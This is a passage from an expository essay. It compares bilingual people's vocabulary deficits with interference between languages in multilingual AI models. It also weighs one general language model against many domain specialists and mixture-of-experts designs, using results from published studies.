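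Some problems also require two skills in the same line of reasoning. A doctor choosing a drug for a patient with a rare genetic disorder may need pharmacology to decide which genetic facts matter, and genetics to decide which drugs to consider. If two copies of a model each handled one subject, they would have to exchange partial conclusions at every step, and neither could use what the other left out.

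A model that has two skills may be unable to combine them. Wang and colleagues gave models a set of numbered texts and asked them to list the numbers of those that belonged to a given class. The models could classify the texts, and when the researchers replaced each text with its correct label, the best models picked out the right numbers almost perfectly. But when the models had to do both in one step, accuracy was 32 points lower than for classification alone, and the gap appeared even with three or five texts. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and someone who noticed the problem could have split this task into two steps. When a task can't be split, the model has to combine the skills itself, and extra copies of a model that can't do so will fail in the same way.

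## Bilingual speakers and multilingual models

A person who speaks two languages hears fewer words of each than someone who speaks only one. Likewise, a model trained on two languages with a fixed number of tokens gets fewer tokens in each. In both cases, researchers can measure how much proficiency in each language drops, and whether learning a second language does any harm beyond reducing exposure.

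### How large the vocabulary gap is

Many studies have found that bilinguals know fewer words in each of their languages than monolinguals do and take longer to find them, a pattern psychologists call the bilingual lexical deficit. *Does bilingualism come with linguistic costs?* (Bylund, Antfolk and colleagues, 2022) pooled 478 comparisons from 130 studies in which adults named pictures, or listed as many words as they could from a category such as vegetables or with a given first letter. The researchers preregistered the analysis, publishing their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose whichever method gave the most striking result.

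After Bylund and colleagues removed 15 extreme results, monolinguals scored 0.52 standard deviations higher on average, so a typical monolingual did better than about 70 per cent of bilinguals. But small studies give noisy results, so some should find no deficit or even a bilingual advantage by chance. Few did, which suggests that some such results went unpublished. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a line relating each result to its precision and used it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. The deficit fell to 0.23 standard deviations, or 0.38 with the extreme results included. They warn that such corrections are prone to error.

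The average also hides large differences between groups of bilinguals. In the table, a positive number means that monolinguals did better.

| Bilinguals compared with monolinguals | Deficit | Deficit after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All bilinguals | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Tested in their first language | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| Tested in their second language | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Tested in a second language learned before age 10 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
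| Tested in a second language learned after age 10 | 1.34 | 0.83 |

The last two rows include only people who learned one language from birth and the other later. When researchers tested such people in their first language, the deficit was 0.01 before correction. Learning another language had not measurably weakened their first, although a strict tradeoff between languages would predict that it should. More than half of the comparisons tested bilinguals in their second language, usually against people who had spoken that language from birth. Much of the overall deficit may therefore come from speaking a language learned later, whether or not the speaker still uses another one.

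People who learned both languages from birth had no statistically significant deficit, but this is weak evidence that they have none, because only about 22 comparisons included them. They still did worse than monolinguals on average, and their average deficit did not differ significantly from that of people who learned their languages one after the other.

### Exposure, age and competition

Divided exposure is the simplest explanation, and one version of it is the weaker links account. Each use of a word strengthens the link between its meaning and its sound, and bilinguals use the words of each language less often. Suppose a monolingual hears 100 million words by age 20, and a bilingual hears 50 million in each language. If a word makes up one in every 10,000, the monolingual has heard it 10,000 times and the bilingual 5,000 times, and both know it well. If it makes up one in every 10 million,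 they have heard it 10 and 5 times, and the difference is more likely to matter. The account therefore predicts a larger deficit for rare words. Picture-naming studies have found this, and Paap, Mason and colleagues (2019), in *Other Language Proficiency Predicts Unique Variance in Verbal Fluency*, call it the most direct evidence for weaker links.

The languages may also compete. A Spanish speaker trying to think of the English word "cucumber" may find that "pepino" comes to mind first and gets in the way. Paap and colleagues looked for signs of this in data on 144 bilingual students in San Francisco, who had one minute to list English words of a given kind. Students who rated their other language more highly listed fewer English words, even after the researchers adjusted for the students' ratings of their own English. But weaker links would produce the same result, because a student who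 speaks more Spanish has usually practised English less.

When the researchers used picture-naming scores instead of the students' own ratings of their English, skill in the other language no longer made a significant difference. That might mean there was no competition, or that competition had already lowered the picture-naming scores. Paap and colleagues conclude that either explanation is possible and that both may contribute.

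According to another account, the age at which someone learns a language matters most, because later languages build on the sounds and words of the first. Bylund and colleagues think their results favour this account. The deficit appeared only in second languages and was larger for people who started later, but it had no significant association with the amount of exposure. However, exposure was averaged over whole groups, which hides differences between individuals. Starting age and exposure are also hard to separate, because a 20-year-old who began a language at 5 has had 15 years of it, while one who began at 12 has had 8.

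Age alone does not easily explain the abilities of heritage speakers, who learn a language at home that differs from the language of the surrounding society. *Modeling lexical abilities of heritage language and L2 speakers* (Fridman, Livni and colleagues, 2024) reports that they usually score higher in the society's language, even though it is the second language for most of them. Many become stronger in it once they start school. In an earlier study of people in the United States who had grown up with Hebrew at home, scores on a Hebrew vocabulary test ranged from 15 to 82 per cent. Learning a language early evidently does not prevent people from losing it when they stop using it.

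Age of learning best predicts where the deficit appears in the pooled data, but its effect probably comes partly from the amount of exposure. Competition between languages has the weakest evidence, since every result that supports it also fits the weaker-links hypothesis.

Bilinguals can know fewer words in each language without knowing fewer in total. Fridman and colleagues cite studies in which bilingual children could name at least as many concepts as monolingual children when a word in either language counted, but they knew of no such study of adults. Bilinguals were also once thought to make up for the deficit in each language with better control of their attention, but according to Bylund and colleagues, recent large studies have found a small effect or none.

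### Translation models of four sizes

AI researchers have a similar problem, which they call the curse of multilinguality: adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at the languages it already handles. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, studied it in models that translate between English and 15 other languages. For each language, they compared a multilingual model with a model of the same size that learned only that language pair. Their score is

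I = (L_pair − L_multi) / L_pair,

where L_pair is the loss of the model trained on one pair and L_multi is the multilingual model's loss on the same pair. If the losses are 2.0 and 2.2, the score is −0.1, which means the other languages made the loss 10 per cent higher. A positive score means that they helped.

In one experiment, models learned to translate English into Spanish from 15.2 million sentence pairs, alongside varying amounts of French, Czech, Russian and Chinese. When Spanish made up a fifth of the data, models with 11 million and 44 million parameters showed severe interference. A model with 176 million parameters showed none, and one with 705 million did better than its Spanish-only counterpart. In a version with a quarter as much Spanish, the largest model's loss on Spanish fell by more than 10 per cent when other languages made up about 97 per cent of the data.

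Shaham and colleagues also trained models on all 15 languages together. The table gives these models' BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The training data included 51.8 million sentence pairs for Czech, 4.5 million for German and 0.3 million for Hindi.

| Parameters | Czech only | Czech, with 14 others | German only | German, with 14 others | Hindi only | Hindi, with 14 others |
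|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 19.6 | 16.7 | 24.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| 44 million | 22.1 | 20.3 | 26.1 | 20.8 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| 176 million | 23.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 4.0 | 12.4 |
| 705 million | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 26.5 | 3.8 | 14.4 |

With this much data, the 176-million-parameter model was still slightly behind in Czech and German, so no single size eliminates interference. The largest multilingual model was ahead in all 15 languages. Its lead in Hindi is partly due to the Hindi-only models getting worse as they grew, probably because they had too few examples. But the multilingual model also beat the best of the four single-pair models in every language.

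When Shaham and colleagues held the amount of data in other languages fixed, splitting it among 1, 4 or 14 languages made only a small difference, as did choosing languages similar to the one they were testing. The size of the model relative to its data mattered much more. A model with 176 million parameters and 15.2 million Spanish examples followed almost the same curve as one with a quarter of the parameters and a quarter of the examples.

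The mix of languages in training also mattered. Developers often use a setting called the temperature to increase the share of training examples that come from languages with little data. At a temperature of 1, a model sees about 330 Czech examples for every Gujarati one, the same ratio as in the data. At 5, which was a common choice, the ratio is about 3 to 1. In the smaller models, higher temperatures improved results for languages with little data but worsened them for languages with a lot. The larger models often did best on both at 1 or 2. Shaham and colleagues suspect that some earlier reports of severe interference resulted from a poor choice of temperature.

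### A formula that includes the number of languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, moved from translation to ordinary text prediction and to larger models. They carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, on text in more than 400 languages, and tested the results in 48. To measure the curse, they trained models of various sizes on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with the same number of tokens in each, and fitted this formula to the loss on any one language:

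L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β.

This is the earlier formula for a model's loss, with L∞ in place of L₀ and two new factors that depend on K, the number of languages. N is still the number of parameters, but D now counts only the tokens in the language being tested. The middle term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the last term is the loss due to limited data. With one language, both new factors equal 1.

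The exponents φ and ψ describe how the capacity and data terms change as languages are added. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11, so quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the capacity term by 4^0.11, or about 1.16. This increase reflects the capacity that the added languages take up in the model. They also found ψ = −0.04, so quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the data term by 4^−0.04, or about 0.95. This decrease reflects positive transfer, in which text in other languages partly substitutes for text in the language being tested.

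These figures assume that each language keeps all its tokens. If the developer quadruples the number of languages but keeps the same model and the same total number of tokens, each language gets a quarter as many. The published results imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15. The data term then rises by about 16 per cent instead of falling by 5, and the total loss above L∞ also rises by about 16 per cent. This case is the closest counterpart to a person who divides a fixed number of hours among more languages.

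A developer can avoid that loss by training a larger model on more data. Longpre and colleagues calculated how to keep the loss on every language unchanged with the least computation. To serve r times as many languages, the number of parameters must grow by r^(φ/α) and the total number of tokens by r^(1 + ψ/β). Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by the product of these factors, r^0.97. In *ATLAS*, a summary on Google's research site, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) give the figures for doubling the number of languages.

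| Languages | Parameters | Total tokens | Tokens per language | Training computation | Computation per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as many | 1.18 | 1.66 | 0.83 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| Four times as many | 1.4 | 2.74 | 0.69 | 3.84 | 0.96 |

A model that covers four times as many languages needs about 31 per cent fewer training tokens for each one, but it is 40 per cent larger. Training it therefore takes only about 4 per cent less computation than training four separate models that each cover a quarter of the languages. Once trained, it needs roughly 1.4 times as much computation for each answer as one of the smaller models.

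The formula explains at least 87 per cent of the variation in the measured losses. But it leaves out the effect of repeating the same text. Longpre and colleagues also fitted it to mixtures of at most 50 languages, so its predictions for several hundred are extrapolations.

### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also measured how much one language helps another. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of one language and noted its loss. They then trained a model of the same size on an equal mixture of that language and a second one, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

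−(d_bi − 2·d_mono) / d_mono,

where d_mono is 42 billion and d_bi is the number of tokens the bilingual model needed. If d_bi is 84 billion, half of them in the original language, the score is 0, because the second language neither helped nor hurt. If it is 63 billion, the score is +0.5. If it is 105 billion, the score is −0.5, and the model needed 52.5 billion tokens of the original language instead of 42 billion.

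The researchers measured this score directly only for pairs among ten languages. They predicted it for the rest of the 1,444 pairs in their matrix from runs in which they trained a multilingual model further on one language and measured the effect on the others. They describe the matrix scores as normalized, so the formula above may not correctly convert them into extra tokens, but they can still be used to compare pairs.

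Language pairs that share a script, such as the Latin alphabet, averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that do not. Sharing a language family also helped, though less. Longpre and colleagues think a shared script matters more than a shared family because a model can reuse the same pieces of words. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13.

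One language often helps another without being helped in return. Across all pairs, the correlation between how much language A helps B and how much B helps A was −0.11, close to zero. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi do not. As the number of parameters grew, interference between languages weakened toward zero, and the scores of pairs that helped each other rose modestly.

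A model that trains on many languages, or that only uses a list of tokens designed for many languages, needs more computation to reach the same loss on a language than a model built for that language alone. The difference was largest for English, which has the most text of its own and so benefits less from other languages than they benefit from it. A customer who needs only English therefore needs more computation with a multilingual model, even if its quality is no worse.

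Making a specialist can still take less additional training when starting from a general model. Longpre and colleagues found that, for models with 2 billion parameters, training an existing multilingual model further on one language gave better results than training from scratch up to about 144 billion tokens. Beyond about 283 billion, training from scratch was better. In between, the better method depended on the language. The comparison does not count the trillion tokens already used to train the multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues do not explain the crossover.

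*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, by He, Benhaim and colleagues, had proposed a simpler rule, in which the loss on a family of languages depends only on that family's share of the training data. Under this rule, it makes no difference which languages make up the rest. Longpre and colleagues tested the simpler rule and their own on mixtures they had not used for fitting. The simpler rule explained 70 per cent of the variation in loss, and theirs explained 82 per cent. For the largest models, the simpler rule did worse than guessing the average.

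### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Shaham and colleagues found no interference in a translation model with 176 million parameters, at least in their Spanish experiment, while Longpre and colleagues found that languages take up capacity in text-prediction models with up to 8 billion parameters. In translation, English is on one side of every example, so all the language pairs share much of the work, whereas a model that predicts ordinary text has to handle any subject in any of its languages.

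The comparisons also hold different amounts of data fixed. Shaham and colleagues gave the multilingual model as many Spanish examples as the Spanish-only model, plus examples in the other languages. Longpre and colleagues plotted loss against the number of languages with the total number of tokens fixed, so a model with 50 languages had a fiftieth as much text in each as a monolingual model. Some of the loss in that plot comes from having less text in each language, an effect that Shaham and colleagues' score excludes.

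The formula separates the two effects and fits the older results. If the developer quadruples the number of languages and keeps the tokens in each language fixed, the capacity term rises by 16 per cent and the data term falls by 5 per cent. The total loss rises if the capacity term is more than about a third as large as the data term, and falls otherwise. Languages therefore interfere with each other in a small model with a lot of text in each language, and help each other in a large model with little text in each. Shaham and colleagues saw the same shift from interference to benefit when they made their models larger or reduced the Spanish data.

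When a developer chooses the model size and amount of data that minimize loss for a given amount of computation, the formula's data term is about three times its capacity term, so the harm and the help nearly cancel. The number of languages is also partly a proxy for the amount of other text. In Longpre and colleagues' mixtures, each added language brought as many tokens as the others, whereas Shaham and colleagues could vary the number of languages without changing the amount of text.

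### Larger and newer experiments

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested the near-cancellation fairly directly in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, 40 billion of them English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When those languages appeared in proportion to the text available, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the researchers used a temperature of 3.3 to give small languages more weight, the English loss rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400.

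In a separate test, they kept the tokens of the original languages fixed each time they doubled the number of languages, and again found little or no harm when the languages kept their natural proportions. They attribute the curse to limited capacity and to the poor quality of much of the text in small languages, not to the number of languages as such. They also note that their models are far smaller than the leading ones.

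A mixture-of-experts model can have more capacity without using much more computation for each answer. It stores many blocks of parameters, called experts, and learns to send each token to only a few of them. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained 64 such models and ordinary ones on 1 to 200 languages, with up to 590 million parameters active for each token. When they expanded the training from 12 languages to 200, keeping the active parameters and the tokens per language fixed, loss on the original 12 rose 83 per cent less in a model with 32 experts than in an ordinary model.

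This is the exception that Goldfeder and colleagues allowed for, a general model that recovers specialization internally. The developers did not have to decide in advance which expert would handle which language. The drawback is the memory needed to store all the experts. The largest model that Dag and colleagues trained used 1.15 billion parameters for each token but stored 21.23 billion.

Dag and colleagues checked individual languages after extra capacity had brought the average loss back to its old level, and found that the model still did worse on many of the original languages. A developer who watches only the average could therefore expand a model and harm some of its existing users without noticing.

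Size also helps models that read text as images instead of tokens. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) kept the data for each language fixed and found that adding languages made such a model worse at the original four on all five tests. A larger model recovered the loss and did best on every test. Unlike in the transfer matrix, adding languages in the same script hurt performance as much as adding new scripts, possibly because these models have no token vocabulary that languages with the same alphabet can share.

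Theory suggests that the capacity a model needs may grow slowly as languages are added. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to preserve its quality. Going from 10 languages to 100 would then take as much extra room as going from 100 to 1,000. The proof shows that a suitable arrangement of representations exists, but not that training will find it, and the same paper reports a curse of multilinguality in actual models. The proof also doesn't cover the words themselves. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) attributes the curse to parameters that a model needs separately for each language.

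In post-training, the effect seems small. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) trained models of several sizes to solve math problems and call software tools in a growing number of languages. Accuracy generally rose or stayed level. It declined clearly only in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), on the tool-calling task after four or five languages.

None of these experiments used models as large as the leading ones. Longpre and colleagues found that only one commercial developer's report, the one on Llama 3, discussed how multilingual training scales, and only briefly. The trend across the model sizes in published experiments suggests that large models lose little from adding languages, but nobody has published a controlled test on models as large as the leading ones.

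### Where the loss can be bought back

People and models both lose some proficiency when a fixed amount of exposure has to cover more languages. People lose it mostly in languages they learned later, and especially in rare words. Models lose it for a similar reason, since many words are arbitrary and can't be worked out from another language. Grammar, subject matter and ways of reasoning carry over more easily.

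The order of learning seems to matter less for models than for people. Foroutan and colleagues trained some models on English alone for the first quarter of the run and then added other languages. The loss on English rose temporarily at each change of mixture, then recovered. By the end, differences in English performance reflected how many English tokens each model had seen, not when it had seen them, and the other languages ended at similar losses whatever the order. Models thus fit the divided-exposure account better than bilingual people do. This was a mild test, however, because every model spent at least the last half of its training on the full mixture, whereas someone who moves abroad and stops using a language gets no such continued exposure.

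A developer can recover most of what the model loses by adding tokens and parameters, but a person cannot do either. Even if people gained as much from transfer between languages as the models do, a person would need 2.74 times as many hours of exposure to know four languages as well as a monolingual knows one.

Some languages have too little text for more money to solve the problem. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. The Swahili text is about a fifth of what the lifelong reader described earlier would read in 60 years. Training on the same text again helps less each time, so a larger budget soon stops improving the model's Swahili unless other languages can help.

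That help depends partly on model size. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which tested mathematical ability with matched questions in 15 languages, found that model size affected performance most, more than how much text exists in the language. But Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, argue that the usual measures do not separate better transfer from better performance in the source language. After correcting for this in twenty models, they found that transfer to under-represented languages had clearly improved over time, but less with model size than they expected.

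## One language model or sixteen specialists for the same training compute

Longpre and colleagues used a fitted formula to estimate that one model covering a set of languages takes about as much training computation as four models that each cover a quarter of them. Seto and colleagues at Apple trained a single model and a set of specialists with the same amount of computation, dividing the text by subject instead of language. Their study directly tests Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that a system gains from concentrating on one domain when resources are limited.

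### How to split a model

Seto and colleagues used a small network to turn each passage in a large collection of web text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. They then used these lists to group the passages into equal-sized clusters, usually 16 of them. They call the clusters domains, although nobody chose the subjects.

They then trained one model on D tokens of text from every cluster, made K copies of it, and trained each copy on D′ more tokens from a single cluster, for a total budget of D + K·D′ tokens. In one run with 1.3-billion-parameter models, the budget was 720 billion tokens, of which 340 billion went to training the shared model. Each of the 16 copies then trained on about 24 billion more, so each specialist saw about half as much text as a single model trained on all clusters with the whole budget.

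For each question, a router compares the opening of the text with the centre of each cluster and passes the text to the copy for the nearest cluster, leaving the other 15 copies unused.

### When splitting starts to pay

Suppose a developer has trained a model on D tokens and has a few tokens left. The developer can continue the joint training, which changes the loss in every domain, or split the model and give each copy a K-th of the remaining tokens. Splitting is better if a token from a domain lowers the loss on that domain more than K times as much as a token from the mixture does. With L as the loss summed over all domains, the break-even point is where

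K × ∂L/∂D = ∂L/∂D′,

and each derivative is the change in loss per extra token of that kind.

For small amounts of training, splitting the compute among 16 specialists beats training one model on an even mixture of their domains only if text from the other domains does net harm. One in 16 tokens of the mixture already comes from each specialist's own domain, so if the other 15 had no effect, the two options would tie. Suppose a batch of medical text lowers the loss on medicine by 16 units, and an equal batch from any other domain lowers it by 0.5. A mixed batch then lowers it by (16 + 15 × 0.5)/16, or about 1.5 units, while splitting gives the medical specialist a sixteenth of a batch, which lowers it by 1 unit. If each batch from another domain instead raised the loss on medicine by 0.2, a mixed batch would lower it by only about 0.8 units, and splitting would win.

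Using a formula fitted to their training runs, Seto and colleagues found that the break-even point comes later for larger models. A developer with a large budget should also continue joint training for some time after that point. As the total budget grows, the best number of joint tokens rises, but their share of the budget falls.

### The phonebook experiment

Seto and colleagues studied the effect of similarity between domains using invented phonebook entries, each with a name of six random letters and a number of 22 random digits. They made two sets of 80,000 entries, which shared either none, half, or all of their entries, and trained a 12.9-million-parameter model to recall the numbers.

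When the two sets were identical, more joint training was always better, since two specialists would only have learned the same entries separately. With no overlap or half overlap, accuracy was highest when 20 to 40 per cent of the budget went to joint training, and it fell towards zero as the joint share rose further. Some joint training probably helped even with no shared entries because both sets have the same format. With twice as much training, the curves kept a similar shape, but splitting at the very start now also gave perfect recall.

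Seto and colleagues suggest that the two sets together hold too much information for one model. Less practice per entry can't explain the result, because with no overlap a single model sees each entry as often as a specialist would. But a rough estimate casts doubt on the capacity explanation. Each number holds about 73 bits, so 160,000 of them need about 12 million bits, plus a little for the names. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the model could store about 46 million bits. The single model apparently failed well before it reached capacity, perhaps because it needed much longer training to use all of it. Training a larger single model on the same entries would help to show whether capacity or training time was the limit.

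### Sixteen specialists on web text

Seto and colleagues found a similar pattern in real text when they trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on pairs of clusters. As the share of the budget spent on joint training rose, loss fell for the two most similar clusters but mostly rose for the most distant pair and a pair in between.

They then trained models with between 100 million and 2.7 billion parameters on all 16 clusters. At 1.3 billion parameters, specialists with no joint training did much worse than a single model at budgets of 120, 240 and 360 billion tokens. Splitting into specialists after about 40 billion tokens of joint training worked about as well as not splitting, and splitting later, near the point the formula recommended, worked better. At 125 million parameters, by contrast, specialists did better than the single model even with no joint training, with up to 200 billion tokens,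 about a hundred times what the standard rule recommends for that size.

The formula predicts the loss on one domain:

loss = E₀ + B/N^κ + A/(D′^α₁ + c·D^α₂) + E_Δ.

The first three terms are the familiar ones for the error that no model can remove, the size of the model and the amount of training, except that joint tokens and domain tokens count at different rates. The last term is the penalty for having trained on everything:

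E_Δ = E_p / [(1 + (N/N_s)^γ₁) × (1 + (D′/D_s)^γ₂)].

The constants N_s and D_s set the scale on which the penalty falls. For a model with no specialist training, half of the maximum penalty E_p remains when the number of parameters N equals N_s, and less remains in a larger model. Seto and colleagues chose this form because they expected that a model of limited capacity could not learn every domain fully. The penalty's decline with model size is therefore partly an assumption, but the formula, when fitted to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, explained 93 per cent of the variation in loss among models with 2.7 billion.

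The study found that a single model can need up to 50 times as much data to match specialists of the same size. This happens at large budgets, where a small model's loss has almost stopped falling and even a small improvement takes much more text. Suppose a model's loss is 2.530 and can never go below 2.500. Lowering it to 2.504, an improvement of about 1 per cent, means shrinking the part due to limited data from 0.030 to 0.004, a factor of 7.5. With the exponent of 0.51 from the widely used fit described earlier, that takes about 52 times as much text. If the specialists' loss were below 2.500, the single model could not match them with any amount of text.

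The gains were clear but much smaller than one might expect from a factor of 50. The 1.3-billion-parameter specialists with the 720-billion-token budget averaged about 9 per cent lower perplexity than the single model on five kinds of specialized text. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as hard to predict. On legal text it was 5.76 for the single model and 4.85 for the specialists, and on mathematics problems it was 8.14 and 7.81.

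### Equal computation, unequal capacity

Sixteen specialists together have sixteen times as many parameters as a single model the size of one specialist, so the comparison holds training computation fixed but not capacity. A fairer comparison is with a single model that has more parameters and is trained on less text, for the same training computation. Seto and colleagues trained one with 6.7 billion parameters on about 140 billion tokens, close to the amount given by the standard rule for that much computation. The table gives the average accuracy of five systems, all trained with the same computation, on eight multiple-choice tests covering subjects such as school science and everyday reasoning.

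| System | Parameters used for each answer | Parameters stored | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 62.3% |
| 16 specialists | 1.3 billion | 21 billion | 64.3% |
| One model | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | 64.2% |
| 16 specialists | 2.7 billion | 43 billion | 65.6% |
| One model | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 65.1% |

Doubling the size of the single model gained almost as much as splitting it into 16. The 6.7-billion-parameter model beat the smaller specialists and lost to the larger ones by about 0.6 points. The larger specialists did better on four of the eight tests and worse on the other four. Without the two tests that favoured them most, the single model would have been about 0.4 points ahead.

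The specialists take less computation to run, because a 2.7-billion-parameter model needs well under half as much for each answer as one with 6.7 billion. A company that answers billions of questions might find that worth the cost of storing 16 models. But the comparison suggests that the small single model did worse mostly because of its limited capacity, which a larger model can remedy.

A smaller study, *KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026), kept the number of parameters closer to equal. It trained three copies of a 410-million-parameter model, one each on computer code, science questions and fiction, and added a router that combined their predictions. A single model of the same size, trained on all three subjects for the same total number of steps, came within 0.5 per cent of the combination's average loss. It did worse than the specialists on code and science but better on fiction, which suggests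 that training on the other subjects helped. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters, slightly more than the three specialists together, clearly beat the combination. It also used more computation, because it trained for the same number of steps and a larger model needs more computation per step.

These models are all small by current standards. Splitting becomes worthwhile later in training for larger models, so specialists derived from a much larger model might gain little unless the developer had far more text and computation than that model needed. Neither study can confirm this. Seto and colleagues' largest specialists had 2.7 billion parameters. Kumaresan also combined specialists with 6.9 billion, but compared specialists with an equally trained single model only at 410 million and 1 billion.

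### Routing errors and questions that span domains

Using a set of specialists also requires choosing the right one. Seto and colleagues' router picked the same cluster from the first 4 tokens of a document as from the full document only 27 per cent of the time. With 32 tokens, or about 24 words, it did so 88 per cent of the time, and with 128 tokens almost always. Short questions are therefore the most likely to reach the wrong specialist.

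An experiment on saving memory shows roughly how much routing errors might lower accuracy. Seto and colleagues answered all the test questions with only 2 of the 16 specialists, so many questions went to a copy that had trained on a different subject. Average accuracy fell by 3.1 points after a joint phase of 10 billion tokens, but by only 1.9 points after one of 120 billion. Routing errors do less harm after long joint training because every copy retains much of the general model's knowledge.

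Routing errors do more harm when the specialists started from a weaker model. Kumaresan's specialists were copies of a model that had completed only 7 per cent of its pretraining. The code specialist's loss on fiction was 2.98, no better than the model it was copied from, while the fiction specialist's was 2.22. In a separate experiment with Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and code, one of three training runs produced a router that sent nearly all Yoruba text to the Tamil specialist. Perplexity on Yoruba was then 41.5 instead of 7.7.

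Similar problems occur when a router chooses among existing models. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that no model was best in every domain, and that routers often failed to pick a capable model when only one or a few candidates could answer a question, which is when a specialist is most valuable.

Seto and colleagues' router sends the whole text to one copy, even when a question has no single right specialist, such as the earlier one about a drug for a patient with a rare genetic disorder. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) tested a related system, in which specialists are small sets of extra parameters attached to a shared model. A classifier correctly identified the subject of 99.7 per cent of prompts, and choosing one specialist for the whole prompt worked marginally better than choosing one for each token. On prompts that mixed mathematics with a reading question, choosing one specialist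 for the whole prompt gave better results on mathematics but considerably worse results on reading.

General models also do poorly on questions that span several disciplines. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models averaged 32.0 per cent on these questions and 38.6 per cent on scientific questions within one discipline. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much crossing disciplines lowers scores. Seto and colleagues' tests consist mostly of short questions on one subject, so their results are weak evidence of how specialists would compare with a general model on questions that span several.

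### Switching on parts of one network

Mixture-of-experts models, like those that Dag and colleagues trained on up to 200 languages, also have separate parameters for different inputs. Language models process text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. In an ordinary (dense) model, each layer uses all its parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are small networks inside a layer, and a router scores them for each token.

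Suppose a layer has four experts and the router gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for some token. The model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the design allows two active experts, the layer runs the first two, multiplies their outputs by 0.64 and 0.24, and adds the results. It doesn't run the other two. The next layer has its own experts and makes a new selection. Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model, and usually penalizes relying too much on a few experts.

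There is good evidence for Goldfeder and colleagues' view that this kind of routing acknowledges the limits of uniform sharing. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion. They gave mixture-of-experts and dense models the same total parameters, training computation and unique text. The mixture-of-experts models could do better, and extra storage can't explain this because the total parameters were equal. Among the 2-billion-parameter models, the best design used about 20 per cent of its parameters for each token. Using fewer parameters per token takes less computation, so the model can process more tokens with the same total computation, in this case by training on the same text more than once.

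But a mixture-of-experts model differs from 16 specialists because it is still one model. Its experts train together on all the text and share the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. They also add their outputs to the same running representation, so when one expert handles a token about a drug and another handles a token about a gene, later layers can use both results. Separate specialists have no shared representation. A routing error in a mixture-of-experts model also affects only one token in one layer, while sending a question to the wrong specialist affects the whole answer.

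Splitting can still help. Seto and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.7 billion of them active for each token, and split it into 16 copies for the last 40 per cent of the training computation. The copies had lower perplexity in every cluster, by 2.2 per cent on average, although about two fifths of the total gain came from one cluster.

### What the experts specialize in

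Whether mixture-of-experts models support the argument for specialists also depends on what the experts do. If each expert handled one subject, the model would resemble a set of specialists. Recent studies differ on how far experts specialize by subject.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, examined three models on questions from nine subject areas. They found a group of 2 to 5 experts in each layer that the router ranked near the top whatever the subject, and that received up to 70 per cent of the total weight. These experts tended to handle question words and common words such as "the" and "in", while technical terms went to many different experts. When the researchers switched off the group in one layer of one model, accuracy fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, depending on the layer. They did not switch off other experts for comparison.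 They also recorded the routing at the last token of each question, which could exaggerate the overlap if questions on different subjects end the same way.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports narrower roles. The researchers used a language model to label hundreds of experts and concluded that most perform specific operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Such an expert may be used only on mathematical documents and still contain no mathematical knowledge.

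Other experts look like subject specialists. *Ban&Pick* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 128 experts per layer in which the router chose one expert for 67 per cent of tokens in programming tasks and almost never otherwise, and chose another often only for mathematics. But removing the frequently used mathematics experts one at a time barely changed the model's output in most cases. How often the router chooses an expert is therefore a poor measure of how much that expert affects the output.

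Specialization by language also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing for Hebrew and English in two models. In one, 73 per cent of the experts were about equally active in both languages, while in the other over half were more active in one language.

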